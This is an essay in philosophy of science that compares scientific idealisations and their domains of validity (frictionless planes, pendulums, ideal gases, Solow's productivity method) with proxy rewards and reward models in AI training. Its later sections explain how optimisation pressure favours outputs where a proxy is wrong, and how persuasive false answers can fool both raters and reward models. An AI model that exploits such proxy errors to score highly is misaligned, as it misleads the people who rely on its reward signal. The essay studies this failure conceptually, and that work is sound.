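# Proxy rewards and scientific idealisations: domains of validity under optimisation

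## What are scientific idealisations and proxy rewards?

An idealisation is a simplifying assumption that scientists build into a model even though they know it is false. A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that designers train an AI system to increase in place of what they actually want. People make both simplifications on purpose, because the system being modelled or the goal itself is too complicated to handle directly. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what makes an idealisation safe to use, and their arguments can help us ask the same question about proxy rewards.

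The standard example of an idealisation is Galileo's frictionless plane. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo imagines a particle moving along a horizontal plane without friction and argues that it would keep the same speed forever. If it runs off the edge, it keeps its horizontal speed while accelerating downwards, so its path is half a parabola.

Galileo knew that no such plane exists. In the dialogue, which the University of Virginia's *Galileo on Projectiles* reprints, a character called Simplicio objects that a truly flat plane would run uphill as it got further from the point nearest the earth's centre, and that the air would slow the particle anyway. Salviati, who speaks for Galileo, concedes both points and agrees that the horizontal motion will not be uniform and the path will not be a parabola. He replies that artillery of the time never carried further than four miles, while the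 centre of the earth is thousands of miles away, so the earth's curvature changes the parabola very little. Air resistance is harder to handle, because it varies with the speed, shape and density of the projectile and follows no exact law that Galileo could give. He therefore advises proving the theorems for the case of no resistance and then applying them "with such limitations as experience will teach". He adds that the experimenter can choose projectiles that are as dense and round as possible, because the air disturbs those least.

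So Galileo asks whether the assumption's error matters for the job, not whether the assumption is true. A model's *tolerance* is the largest error acceptable for a given use, and its *domain of validity* is the range of conditions in which the error stays below that tolerance. A gunner and an astronomer can use the same false assumption with different tolerances, and so different domains.

It is hard to say which falsehoods are acceptable idealisations. In *Idealization*, Ladyman notes that physicists accept the perfectly efficient Carnot engine as a legitimate part of thermodynamics, though nobody can build one, yet reject a machine that does nothing except turn heat completely into work. Ladyman thinks it does little to explain the difference to say that only the second machine breaks the laws of nature, because the laws contain idealisations too.

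### Idealisation, abstraction and approximation

Idealisation is easy to confuse with abstraction, which means leaving a feature out without claiming anything about it. Roman Frigg and Stephan Hartmann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, give the example of a mechanical model of the planets that describes their positions over time and mentions none of their other properties. Omitting those properties makes the description incomplete but not false. A model of motion on an ice rink that sets the friction of the ice to zero is an idealisation, because real ice has a little friction. Many models combine the two. The planetary model, for example, also treats the planets as perfect spheres, which they aren't.

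(Usage varies. Some philosophers, Nancy Cartwright among them, also apply the word "abstraction" to the neglect of a cause that really does operate. The narrow sense is more useful for what follows.)

An idealisation is at least stated explicitly. Mäki's *The truth of false idealizations in modeling* contrasts assumptions that economists write down, such as "exports and imports are zero", with things they silently omit, such as any role for fairness in a market. Both keep something out of the model, but only the written assumption gives readers a plainly false sentence to question.

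The other neighbour is approximation. John Norton, a philosopher of physics, defines an approximation as an inexact description of the real system, whereas an idealisation brings in a second system, real or imaginary, to stand in for the real one. Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, goes through Norton's example. A body of unit mass falls from rest through a medium that resists it slightly, with a small friction coefficient μ. Its speed v obeys

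dv/dt = g − μv,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The solution, written out as a series, is

v(t) = (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)) = gt − gμt²/2 + gμ²t³/6 − …

If μ is small, a physicist can keep only the first term and say that the body's speed is about gt. This is an approximation, a slightly inaccurate statement about the real body. She can instead imagine a body falling in a vacuum, for which μ is zero and the speed is exactly gt. This is an idealisation, because the statement is exactly true of an imaginary body. Both methods give the same formula and carry the same practical risk, because the terms it omits grow as the real body falls.

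### What justifies an idealisation

The philosopher Ernan McMullin coined the term "Galilean idealisation" in 1985. He used it to mean the "deliberate simplifying of something complicated" in order to understand it at least partly, and he distinguished two kinds. In *construct idealisation*, the scientist simplifies the model, for instance by treating a small patch of the earth's surface as flat. In *causal idealisation*, she simplifies the situation, either by designing an experiment that suppresses the unwanted causes or by imagining the situation without them. Galileo's use of dense, round projectiles is causal idealisation, because he adjusts the physical situation to fit the theorem.

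Ladyman recounts that McMullin further divided construct idealisation into *formal* and *material* idealisation. Calculating planetary orbits with the sun at rest is a formal idealisation, because it simplifies a factor known to be relevant. Leaving open what the sun is made of is a material idealisation, because the omitted detail makes no difference to the sun's pull on the planets. By the definitions above, this omission is closer to an abstraction.

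McMullin justifies an idealisation by the success of later corrections to the model. A physicist who has solved the frictionless case, for example, can add a friction coefficient and get a more accurate model. *De-idealisation* means putting an omitted factor back, or otherwise checking how much its omission matters. When such corrections keep working, McMullin takes this as evidence that the original model captured something of the object's real structure. Bakshi criticises part of this argument, calling the claim that the technique works only if the model already idealises the real structure "a cheap way out".

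A more damaging objection, discussed by Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, is that some idealisations can't be removed without dismantling the whole model. If de-idealisation is what justifies a false assumption, these idealisations are unjustified, though scientists rely on them. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, answer that philosophers have made the standard for de-idealisation too strict. They relax the requirement on how close a model must come to a more realistic one, and find several procedures in physics that still serve as checks on idealisations.

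Perhaps the trouble comes from looking for one justification. Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), defined idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories, and argued that scientists do this for different reasons:

- **Galilean idealisation** makes a problem solvable. The frictionless ice rink is an example. The justification is practical and in principle temporary, since the scientist expects to remove the distortion when better mathematics or faster computers allow.
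- **Minimalist idealisation** keeps only the core causes of a phenomenon. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the car market fits the description: it explains the price gap between new and used cars purely by the fact that sellers know more than buyers. The justification is explanatory. Adding everything else that affects car prices would bury the cause that Akerlof wanted to show.
- **Multiple-models idealisation** uses several models that contradict one another. Nuclear physicists treat the nucleus as a drop of liquid for some purposes and as particles arranged in shells for others. The justification is that no single model serves every purpose.

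Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) defend the same division in *Idealization* and conclude that idealisation is not a unified concept. Walmsley argues in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization* that the division misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important modern case of scientists using many models at once. Mäki objects to Weisberg's view that minimalist idealisation is not at all pragmatic, because which causes count as "core" depends on the question the modeller is trying to answer. This objection seems right, and it means that even a minimalist model is useful only for particular purposes.

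### The same sentence, doing three jobs

Economists had a similar dispute, and it produced the distinction that matters most for proxy rewards. Milton Friedman had defended economics against the charge of unrealistic assumptions by claiming that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". The philosopher Alan Musgrave (1981) replied in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* that Friedman had conflated three kinds of assumption that serve different functions.

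Musgrave's example was "the government has a balanced budget". An economist who writes this might mean that deficits and surpluses have too little effect on what she is explaining to matter. Musgrave calls this a *negligibility assumption*. She might instead mean that her theory applies only to countries where the budget does balance, which is a *domain assumption*. Or she might mean that she will work out the simple case first and add deficits later, which is a *heuristic assumption*.

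These claims fail in different ways. The negligibility assumption is about the deficit's effects, so it can be true even if every government runs a deficit. If it is false, the theory gives wrong answers. The domain assumption can't make the theory's answers wrong in this way, but the theory covers few governments if few balance their budgets. The heuristic assumption implies nothing yet about any real economy.

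Musgrave conjectured that an assumption can change roles under criticism. Suppose the economist begins by claiming that deficits are negligible, and a critic shows that they change her results a good deal. She can reply that her theory was about balanced budgets all along, so the critic's evidence comes from outside its domain and no longer refutes it. If the critic then points out that hardly any real budget balances, she can retreat again and call the assumption a first step. Musgrave worried that nobody would notice these retreats, because each one gives up a substantial claim without changing the wording of the assumption in her paper.

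Retreating to a domain assumption is often honest and useful. A physicist who can't truthfully say that friction never matters can still say that a result holds where friction is small. But anyone who uses the result then has to find out whether their case lies inside that domain.

Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, refined the scheme, partly by separating an effect too small to matter from one too small to detect. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, added *tractability assumptions*, which a scientist makes because she can't solve the problem otherwise. His main case is Robert Solow's 1957 method for measuring productivity growth. The method requires a firm's cost of producing one more unit, which statistical agencies do not report. Solow assumed perfect competition, under which this cost equals the price, so he could use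 observable prices in its place. Later economists dropped the assumption and argued that part of the rise in productivity his method recorded in booms, and part of the fall in recessions, was really the gap between price and cost.

### Proxy rewards

Designers of AI systems also substitute measurable quantities for unmeasurable ones, but what they replace is the system's goal. The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. For a chatbot, it might be answers that are true and useful to the person asking. Nobody has a formula for this, and having people carefully judge every answer would be far too slow and expensive because training involves enormous numbers of them. So the designer picks a *proxy reward* (or "proxy"), something a computer can calculate that usually goes up when the true objective does.

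Schools, for example, want children to understand mathematics and be able to use it years later. They can't observe that directly at the end of the school year, so they set an exam. Among pupils who have simply attended their lessons, a higher mark is fairly good evidence of better understanding. The mark can still be too high or too low for a particular child. The gap between the proxy and the true objective, measured on the same scale, is the *proxy error*.

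In many AI systems the examiner is itself a neural network. To build this *reward model*, designers show people pairs of outputs and ask which one is better. They then train the network to give each output a number that predicts these choices. In the usual version, if outputs A and B get scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two scores are equal, people should choose A half the time, and if A leads by 2 points, they should choose it about 88% of the time. Designers build the network to score outputs that no person has looked at, and they use it this way once it predicts the collected judgements well.

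The system being trained chooses its actions or outputs by a rule called its *policy*. For a language model, the policy amounts to a set of probabilities for what to write next. The policy produces some answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. The average score rises as this cycle repeats, typically many thousands of times, but no step measures the true objective.

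The *optimisation pressure* of such a process is how strongly it favours high-scoring options over those the system would otherwise produce. In the simplest case, which involves no training, the policy as it was before optimisation (the *reference policy*) writes n answers to a question, and the designer keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1 there is no pressure, because she keeps whatever the reference policy writes. With n = 2 there is a little. With n = 1,000 she keeps an answer from roughly the top tenth of a per cent by score, which she would almost never have seen otherwise. Training applies pressure by changing the policy so that it routinely produces high-scoring answers that were previously rare.

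In schools, the pressure comes from tying money or jobs to the marks. A teacher can raise the marks by teaching more mathematics or by drilling the six question types that come up every year. Goodhart's law, named after an economist writing about monetary policy, is the generalisation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A physicist who ignores friction can say roughly how large its effect is and for which purposes that is small enough to ignore. Like Galileo, she can also choose cases where the effect is even smaller. A reward designer may have checked her proxy just as carefully on the reference policy's outputs. But optimisation then selects outputs by their proxy scores, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the proxy is accurate for that output. Is the designer still as justified in using her simplification as the physicist is?

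## How do scientists know where an idealisation stops holding?

In simple mechanics, a physicist can calculate where an idealisation stops holding. She solves the problem with the omitted factor included, compares the result with the idealised one, and finds the conditions under which the two differ by more than she will accept. A crate sliding down a ramp is a simple example.

### A crate on a ramp

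Suppose the crate starts from rest at height h and slides down a straight ramp that makes an angle θ with the ground. Without friction, all of the energy it had from its height, mgh, becomes energy of motion, ½mv². The mass cancels, and the speed at the bottom is

v = √(2gh).

For a ramp 2 metres high this is about 6.3 metres per second, whatever the slope.

Now put friction back. The crate presses on the ramp with a force mg cos θ, and friction resists the sliding with μ times that force, where μ is the friction coefficient. The ramp is h/sin θ long. Friction therefore removes energy equal to force times distance, which comes to μmgh cot θ, and the speed at the bottom is

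v = √(2gh(1 − μ cot θ)).

The true speed is thus √(1 − μ cot θ) times the frictionless prediction. Take μ = 0.1, a fairly slippery surface. At 45° the crate reaches 95% of the predicted speed, at 20° it reaches 85%, and at 10° only 66%. A shallow ramp is worse because it is longer for the same height and the crate presses on it harder. Below about 5.7° the crate doesn't slide at all, while the frictionless formula still gives 6.3 metres per second. (This takes the friction on a resting crate to equal the friction on a moving one. In practice it is usually a little higher.)

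If the physicist can accept an error of 10%, she needs √(1 − μ cot θ) to be at least 0.9. That means μ cot θ can be at most 0.19, so tan θ must be at least 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Her domain of validity is slopes above about 28°. With a different tolerance she gets a different domain for the same crate and the same false assumption:

| Largest acceptable error | Slopes where the frictionless formula is good enough (μ = 0.1) |
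|---|---|
| 20% | above about 16° |
| 10% | above about 28° |
| 5% | above about 46° |
| 1% | above about 79° |

The slope doesn't appear anywhere in the frictionless formula. Somebody who knew only that formula would have no reason to suspect that the slope matters, let alone that 28° is a boundary. (The table also assumes that somebody hands her the ramp, rather than choosing it by searching for the best predicted result.)

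### A pendulum

The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum of length L is 2π√(L/g). To get it, physicists replace sin θ with θ in the equation of motion, where θ is the pendulum's angle from the vertical in radians. The replacement is exact only when the pendulum hangs straight down. Solving the original equation gives a longer period,

T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …),

where θ₀ is the largest angle of the swing. At 10° the first correction, θ₀²/16, is about 0.2%. At 90° the real period is about 18% longer than the textbook formula gives. The first correction on its own comes to only 15% there, so the estimate of the error has a limited domain too.

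An error of 0.2% is too small to notice with a stopwatch over a few swings. But a clock would lose nearly three minutes a day if its maker set the pendulum's length from the textbook formula and let it swing through 10°. Luo and Chua use the same replacement of sin θ by θ to argue that a tolerance can depend on the use without being arbitrary. Whether an astronomer's instruments can detect the error depends on the instruments and the sky, not on her taste.

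### What made these limits knowable

In both cases the physicist gets the correction from a fuller theory, which only has to be more accurate than the idealisation in the respect she is checking. The crate formula with friction can correct the frictionless one even though it treats μ as constant and ignores air resistance, which would matter on a ramp hundreds of metres high.

She can also measure μ, the parameter in the correction, independently. She tilts a board with the crate on it until the crate starts to slide. The tangent of that angle is μ, so she doesn't need to time any crates. If she could infer μ only from how far the speed fell short of the prediction, she would find out that a ramp was outside the domain only after the formula had failed on it. Even an imprecise measurement helps. If she knows only that μ is between 0.08 and 0.12, the boundary for a 10% error is somewhere between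 23° and 32°, so to be safe she can use the formula only on slopes above 32°.

Finally, she has a tolerance, which is the largest error she can accept given what she wants the answer for. The correction formula gives an error for every slope, and she needs the tolerance to determine the slope at which the idealisation stops holding.

### Established theories

Fritz Rohrlich, a physicist, and Larry Hardin, a philosopher, applied much the same reasoning to whole theories. *Established Theories* (Rohrlich and Hardin, 1983) defines an established theory as a mature theory with known validity limits. The paper defends scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories are at least approximately true, against the philosopher Larry Laudan. The history of science is a problem for realists because theories "seem to have an expiry date", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism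 and Theory Change in Science* puts it. Rohrlich and Hardin reply that a new theory doesn't falsify an established one, because the established theory still holds within its validity limits. The limits also make "approximately true" a quantitative claim.

In Newtonian mechanics, a moving body has momentum mv, which is √(1 − v²/c²) times the value in special relativity, where c is the speed of light. The factor has the same form as the one for the crate, with v²/c² in place of μ cot θ. Newton's formula is therefore accurate to within 10% as long as v²/c² is at most 0.19, the same limit as before, which corresponds to about 44% of the speed of light. For an airliner, the error is less than one part in a trillion.

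The physicist Charles Misner tentatively calls a similar category "certified theories". In *Should scientists think harder about explaining the concept “theory”?* (Physics Today, 2015), he describes them as "immune from worry about falsification by a future experiment since they've already been falsified". We know where Newtonian mechanics fails, and engineers still use it everywhere else.

But scientists usually discover a theory's limits late. *Beables, Primitive Ontology and Beyond* (2021) quotes David Bohm's observation that people regarded Newton's laws as absolute and final for over two hundred years before quantum theory and relativity revealed their limits. By Rohrlich and Hardin's definition, Newtonian mechanics was not yet an established theory in 1850. Engineers then were working well inside its domain, but they couldn't have calculated where that domain ended. They had a long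 record of the theory working at the speeds they had tried.

A record like that is good evidence for using a theory under the recorded conditions, but it doesn't show how fast the errors grow outside them. Writers easily mix up these two kinds of knowledge. Discover's *The Effective Field Theory of Everyday Life Revisited* first claims that physicists know the range in which the Standard Model of particle physics is valid, then replaces this with a considerably weaker claim: "Or at least, we know where we have tested the theory".

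Validity limits may also make a theory too easy to protect. Jones (2013), in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, discusses Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges. According to a standard physics textbook, nobody has ever found an exception to it. Yet two metal balls with similar charges, which should repel each other, can attract when they are very close together. Jones argues that physicists don't count this against the law because they implicitly restrict it to bodies that are small compared with the distance between them. He acknowledges the suspicion that such charitable readings could make any idealised law trivially true. A physicist who excludes each case after the law fails in it would be making the retreat that Musgrave complained about in economics.

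I think the independent measurement answers this worry. Anyone can measure the size of the balls and the gap between them before checking the force, so the restriction rules cases out in advance. The worry seems fair where no such measurement exists.

Jones also quotes Rohrlich's later and stronger claim that "an equation in physics is strictly meaningless unless its validity domain is known". This can't be right as it stands, because Newton didn't know the validity domain of his equations, and they still had meaning for him. Textbook writers are much less strict than Rohrlich. One textbook that Jones surveys introduces the ideal gas law as valid at any pressure and temperature, and another restricts it, for real gases, to roughly room temperature and pressures of about one atmosphere or less.

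### Models that do not come apart

The crate is a convenient example because the physicist can remove friction or put it back without changing the rest of the model. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many of the best scientific models can't be separated like this. Philosophers often defend an idealised model by claiming that its accurate parts account for its success, while its false parts distort only things that don't matter. Rice points out that this defence works only if the model and the real system both divide into separable parts, and the model's accurate parts correspond to the parts of the system that make a difference.

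Rice's main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of n moles of gas. Physicists derive it by assuming, among other things, that molecules take up no room, exert no forces on one another at a distance, and have statistically independent velocities. Rice asks what the law would look like without these assumptions, and which part of it is accurate. He thinks neither question has an answer, because physicists need the assumptions to apply the statistics at all.

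He may well be right about that, but physicists can still find out where the law fails. The van der Waals equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT,

contains a constant a for the attraction between molecules and a constant b for the room they take up, and it becomes the ideal gas law when both are zero. Take one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin. In a 25-litre container the two equations give pressures that differ by about 0.4%. Squeeze the gas into one litre and the van der Waals pressure is about 10% lower than the ideal one. Nobody had to identify the accurate part of the ideal gas law to calculate this. They only had to compare its output with that of a better equation. So Rice's argument is mostly about how a false model manages to *explain* anything. Knowing the limits of its predictions is a different and often easier matter.

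Rice's biological example is the Hardy–Weinberg model, which assumes an infinite population with random mating and no selection, mutation or migration. If two versions of a gene occur in proportions p and q, the model predicts that the three possible genotypes occur in proportions p², 2pq and q², and that these proportions stay constant. Rice objects that the assumptions distort factors that make a difference. For instance, every real population is finite, so the proportions drift by chance.

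Biologists can work out how much drift to expect. In the standard model of a breeding population of size N, the typical chance change in an allele's frequency p over one generation is √(pq/2N), where q = 1 − p. Starting from p = 0.5, this is 0.05 for a population of 50 and 0.005 for a population of 5,000. After fifty generations, the typical drift is about 0.31 in the small population, so p could end up almost anywhere between 0 and 1, but only about 0.035 in the large one. A biologist who can tolerate an error of 0.05 in p can therefore ignore drift for fifty generations in the large population but not in the small one. N is harder to measure than a friction coefficient, because it is the effective population size, which is usually smaller than the number of animals.

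I think Rice's argument is stronger when several omitted factors interact. In a small population, drift can swamp selection, so a biologist can't estimate the error from ignoring selection without also knowing the population size, N. A biologist who checks each false assumption separately, with the others left in place, may then badly misjudge the combined error.

Rice justifies such models differently, by appealing to universality, the fact that systems with very different parts sometimes show the same large-scale behaviour. Fluids and magnets behave alike near certain critical temperatures, and many species settle at a one-to-one sex ratio despite inheriting sex in different ways. If an unrealistic model belongs to the same universality class as the real system, a scientist can learn from it how one large-scale quantity depends on another. But Rice also allows scientists to rely on a class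 before anyone has worked out exactly which systems belong to it, so they may have good reason to use a model without knowing where it stops working.

### Looser ways of checking

Rice is one of several critics of the idea that de-idealisation justifies idealised models. Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan argued in 2019 that this idea misrepresents how scientists work. In their view, scientists don't start with the full complexity of the world and subtract from it, so they can't reverse the subtraction. Angela Potochnik argued in 2017 that some idealisations are permanent because nobody aims to remove them, and that scientists make little effort to control their influence.

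Luo and Chua think that both criticisms apply only to "full" de-idealisation, which would take a model back to a complete description of its target. Nobody has such a description. A scientist can instead compare her model with something more realistic that still has idealisations of its own. Physicists do this in at least four ways.

**Varying a parameter within one family of models.** The physicist shows that the realistic answer approaches the idealised one as the parameter shrinks, and derives a formula for the error. The crate and the van der Waals equation are both examples. Phase transitions such as boiling are an apparent counterexample, because the standard treatment assumes infinitely many particles, and Rice counts this among the assumptions that physicists can't do without. However, Luo and Chua cite later work showing that a large but finite number is enough to account for what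 we observe. They concede that the method sometimes fails. For example, it can't justify treating spacetime as flat by letting the cosmological constant, which curves empty space, shrink to zero, because the energy jumps when the constant reaches zero.

Scientists can test an idealisation by comparing different models of the same thing. The first models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities at their centres were artefacts of that assumption. In the 1960s Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities can arise without the symmetry, though they defined a singularity differently and had to assume that a certain kind of light-trapping surface exists. Later work showed that such surfaces form under fairly general conditions.

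Scientists can judge an idealisation by comparing it with one used in a model of something else. Physicists can define the energy of a gravitational wave precisely only by assuming that spacetime is flat infinitely far away. Henrique Gomes and Carlo Rovelli defended this idealisation in 2024 by comparing gravitational waves with radio waves, which everyone agrees carry energy. Engineers also have to be far from an aerial before they can separate the wave from the rest of the field, and the error shrinks with distance in the same way in both cases.

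**Tracking the gap between predictions and measurements.** Early calculations from Newton's law of gravitation gave only half the observed rate at which the moon's orbit rotates, and some astronomers began to doubt the law. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation to the next order of approximation, and the gap closed. Luo and Chua hold that a model's support comes from a long history of refinements that narrow the gap. By contrast, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom matched a key measured constant of hydrogen to three figures, but later versions ran into discrepancies that no refinement removed, and physicists gave the model up.

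Their evidence for this last method is uneven. They credit the Ising model, a highly simplified model of magnets that physicists later applied to fluids, with predicting a number that describes how a fluid's pressure changes near its critical point better than its rivals did in the 1960s. The rivals gave 3, the Ising model gave about 5.2, and the measurements suggested about 4.2, so the Ising model's error was only slightly smaller, at 1.0 against 1.2. The gap between the Ising model's prediction and the measurements narrowed as both the model and the experiments improved, which is stronger evidence.

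Luo and Chua make a good case that scientists do check their idealisations, but only the first method reliably gives a boundary like the crate's 28°. The black hole theorems show that singularities don't depend on perfect symmetry, but they don't give an error percentage. Tracking the gap does give a number, but only within the range of conditions that someone has measured.

### Where the limits are unknown

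Scientists therefore know an idealisation's limits mostly in fields with well-defined theories that connect to better ones. Rohrlich and Hardin draw heavily on the physical sciences, and Misner confines his scheme to fields such as physics, chemistry and genetics. Even physicists don't know a theory's limits when there is no fuller theory yet to correct it. Evolutionary biologists often use models of optimal behaviour without knowing exactly which populations share the pattern, so they don't know the limits of those models either.

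Economics is the clearest contrast with the crate, because economists often lack an independent measurement. As Hindriks describes it, Solow's method leaves one equation with two unknowns, productivity growth and the mark-up (the ratio of price to the cost of one more unit). Solow assumed perfect competition, which fixed the mark-up at one. In the 1980s Robert Hall instead assumed that productivity growth was steady apart from random variation unrelated to booms and recessions, and solved for the mark-up.

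Hall's case against perfect competition therefore rested on an assumption that economists disputed. He thought that shocks to productivity were too small a cause of booms and recessions to worry about, while real business cycle theorists thought they were a major cause. Neither side could settle the question by experiment, and Hall wrote that both views were "consistent with the principal evidence" and that the choice came down to prior beliefs.

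In 1995 Werner Roeger found a way to drop Hall's assumption. He took a second version of Solow's measure, built from prices instead of quantities, and subtracted it from the first, which cancelled out productivity growth. Once he allowed for a mark-up, he could explain more than 90% of the difference between the two versions. But Roeger still had to assume that doubling a firm's inputs exactly doubles its output. Solow had made the same assumption, and he left farming out of his calculations partly because he didn't believe it held there. Solow had a rough idea of where his model was unreliable, but no way to measure the error in the industries he kept.

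## Is a proxy reward an idealisation in the scientific sense?

Like Solow, a reward designer often cannot measure the error in the cases she keeps. That similarity alone doesn't make a proxy reward an idealisation, because Solow was describing an economy, while she is setting a goal for a system.

The case for calling a proxy reward an idealisation is fairly strong. A designer who trains a chatbot on people's ratings knows that a highly rated answer isn't always a good one. She treats rating and quality as the same anyway, because she can compute a predicted rating but not how good an answer is. This is a deliberately false assumption, made for tractability. She has usually checked it on a sample of outputs and found it accurate enough there, much as a gunner might check Galileo's parabola at short range.

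The fact that a reward concerns what ought to happen doesn't seem to stop it from being an idealisation, because philosophers already apply that concept to theories of how people ought to reason. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that so-called norms of rationality are often just idealisations that make life easier, and compares them with the assumption that fluids are incompressible. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, argues similarly about Bayesian theories of belief, which represent a person's confidence in each proposition by an exact number. Nobody's confidence is that precise, and Roussos treats the precision as an idealisation like the frictionless plane. He adds that a model's purpose and its idealisations together restrict the domain in which its results apply. Titelbaum (2021), in *Normative Modeling*, likewise counts domains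 of applicability among the central elements of all modelling, including the modelling of norms.

Anyone who sets up an optimisation problem has to simplify both the world and the goal. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, describe a delivery company that plans its routes by assuming that each truck gets a fixed number of miles per gallon. Real fuel use varies with speed and traffic lights, so this is an ordinary idealisation about trucks. The company must also choose a goal for the routes, and if it chooses the lowest fuel bill, it leaves out how tired the drivers get. The fuel bill is then a proxy for what the company wants from its routes, and whether it is the same kind of simplification as the fixed miles per gallon depends on what sort of proxy it is.

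### Three sorts of proxy

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth represents a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that might matter. A true utility function takes the whole list and gives the value of the state. A designer who can't write that function down can replace it in at least three ways.

She can use a *subset proxy*, which depends on only some of the features. Neth's example is a university department that measures research success by counting publications, ignoring how original or significant they are. Suppose that success is really p + wq, where p is the number of papers, q is their significance and w is how much significance matters. Counting papers amounts to setting w to zero, just as the physicist sets the friction coefficient μ to zero. As a description of somebody's output, the count merely omits significance, which makes it an abstraction. But once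 the department ranks its researchers by the count, it is acting as if significance did not matter, which is false.

She can instead keep all the features and use a simpler formula. Suppose that an answer's true value is 0.7 times its accuracy plus 0.3 times its clarity, each marked out of ten. The designer doesn't know these weights, so she gives accuracy and clarity equal weight. The proxy error is then

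(0.5x + 0.5y) − (0.7x + 0.3y) = 0.2(y − x),

where x is accuracy and y is clarity. If she can tolerate an error of half a point, her domain of validity is answers whose accuracy and clarity differ by no more than 2.5 points. A clear but wrong answer, with 9 for clarity and 2 for accuracy, gets 5.5 when it is worth 4.1. This closely resembles the textbook formula for the pendulum, which is good for small swings.

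She can work out this boundary exactly only if she knows the true weights, in which case she would have used them instead of the proxy. But a rough estimate of the weights is enough to approximate the boundary, as it was with friction. If she is confident that the weight on accuracy is between 0.6 and 0.8, with the rest on clarity, the error is at most 0.3 times the gap. She can then trust the proxy when the gap is below about 1.7 points.

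Finally, she can use a *correlated proxy*, a different quantity that tends to rise and fall with the one she cares about. Somebody who wants people to be happy might count smiles. Ignoring friction gives a simplified description of the crate's motion, but a smile is a sign of happiness, just as the height of mercury in a tube is a sign of temperature. Neither sign is an idealisation of the thing it indicates.

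The *use* of a correlated proxy does rest on an idealisation, though. Anyone who counts smiles to find out how happy people are assumes that people smile when they are happy and not otherwise. That assumption is false, but we can ask when it is close enough to true. In Solow's method, likewise, the idealisation was perfect competition, not the price that stood in for cost. An instrument can have limits too. A mercury thermometer, for example, is useless below about −39°C, where mercury freezes.

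Many proxies in practice are mixtures. An exam mark covers only some of the mathematics a child has learned, and performance on the day is a sign of understanding rather than a part of it. A reward model is at least two steps from the true objective, because it predicts people's choices with varying accuracy, and those choices are a sign of which answer was better. Even a model that predicted every choice perfectly would be a correlated proxy.

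### Reasons to doubt the comparison

A physicist can add friction back into a model because she has a formula for it from mechanics, but the department has no theory of how many extra papers make up for a loss of originality. McMullin justified idealisations by the success of later corrections, and by that standard the paper count looks more like a guess than an idealisation.

Optimisation theory does supply one kind of correction. Many problems are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers use approximation algorithms, some of which have provable guarantees. Laufer and colleagues define an α-approximation algorithm as one whose solution always has a value within a factor α of the best possible. In a maximisation problem with α = 0.9, the company knows that its plan reaches at least 90% of the maximum. However, the guarantee covers only the objective that the company wrote down, and does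 not bound the distance between that objective and what the company wanted.

The best reply is that scientists often lack such a correction too, because they can't always separate a model's distortions from the rest of it, as Rice also argues in *Idealized models, holistic distortions, and universality* (2018). If biologists can use models whose false assumptions they can't remove one by one, a reward can be an idealisation without a correction formula. This reply seems right about what "idealisation" means, but it is less reassuring about safety, because the scientists who lack a correction often don't know their models' limits either.

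The physicist can measure μ by tilting a board, without timing any crates, but there is no obvious equivalent way to measure how helpful an answer is, or whether a child will still be able to use her mathematics in ten years. Neth points out that it can be hard to tell even whether optimising a proxy is making things better or worse, because its effects may be delayed or something unrelated to the proxy may be causing the change.

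But designers can measure some of the true objective. They can hold out answers from the reward model's training and have careful judges, with plenty of time and access to references, compare them in pairs. If the judges agree with the reward model's ranking on 80% of 400 randomly chosen pairs, the designers know the rate of agreement for answers of that kind to within about four percentage points. This measures the proxy independently and with known precision, but it can't detect errors that the judges also make. If a persuasive false claim fools them, for example, the reward model may be wrong about it and appear to be right.

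Scientists also have to work with partial measurements. Wendy Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2024) lists limited observations of the target system and the opacity of the model among the obstacles to judging a model's quality. So a reward designer's difficulty differs from a scientist's only in degree, though the difference can be large. Reward designers may have no agreed unit for what they want to measure, whereas glaciologists agree on what a metre of ice is.

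The next objection is that making a prediction does not change the thing being predicted. A physicist who ignores friction does not alter the ramp, but a training algorithm uses the reward to change how the system behaves. Laufer and colleagues make a related distinction between optimisation that "describes rather than dictates" and optimisation that guides a decision. A biologist might assume that animals maximise their number of offspring in order to explain their behaviour, while a bus company that maximises passenger numbers changes where its buses go.

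This difference between uses is real, but it doesn't separate science from reward design. Engineers search for the lightest structure that will hold according to an idealised model, and some structures chosen this way are unusually prone to buckling. Galileo also selected cases when he recommended dense, round projectiles, but he selected ones where his assumption was nearly true. An optimiser selects cases with high scores, whether or not the proxy is accurate for them.

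People and algorithms also treat a model's oddities differently. Roussos notes that a model needs something like the key to a map, to show which of its features the user should read into the world. He introduces modelling with a pond of fish whose population, as a fraction N of what the pond can hold, changes each week to 4N(1 − N). If the pond starts half full, the equation gives a full pond after one week and no fish after two. An ecologist would disregard this prediction and conclude that the equation is no good near a full pond. Ordinary reward training has no such key. If the reward model gives a high score to an absurd answer, the algorithm makes similar answers more likely, unless the designers have included something to prevent it.

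The last doubt is that a proxy reward may have nothing to approximate. The crate has a true speed at the bottom of the ramp, but an answer's quality may have no true value, because people disagree about what makes an answer good and may not have settled views of their own.

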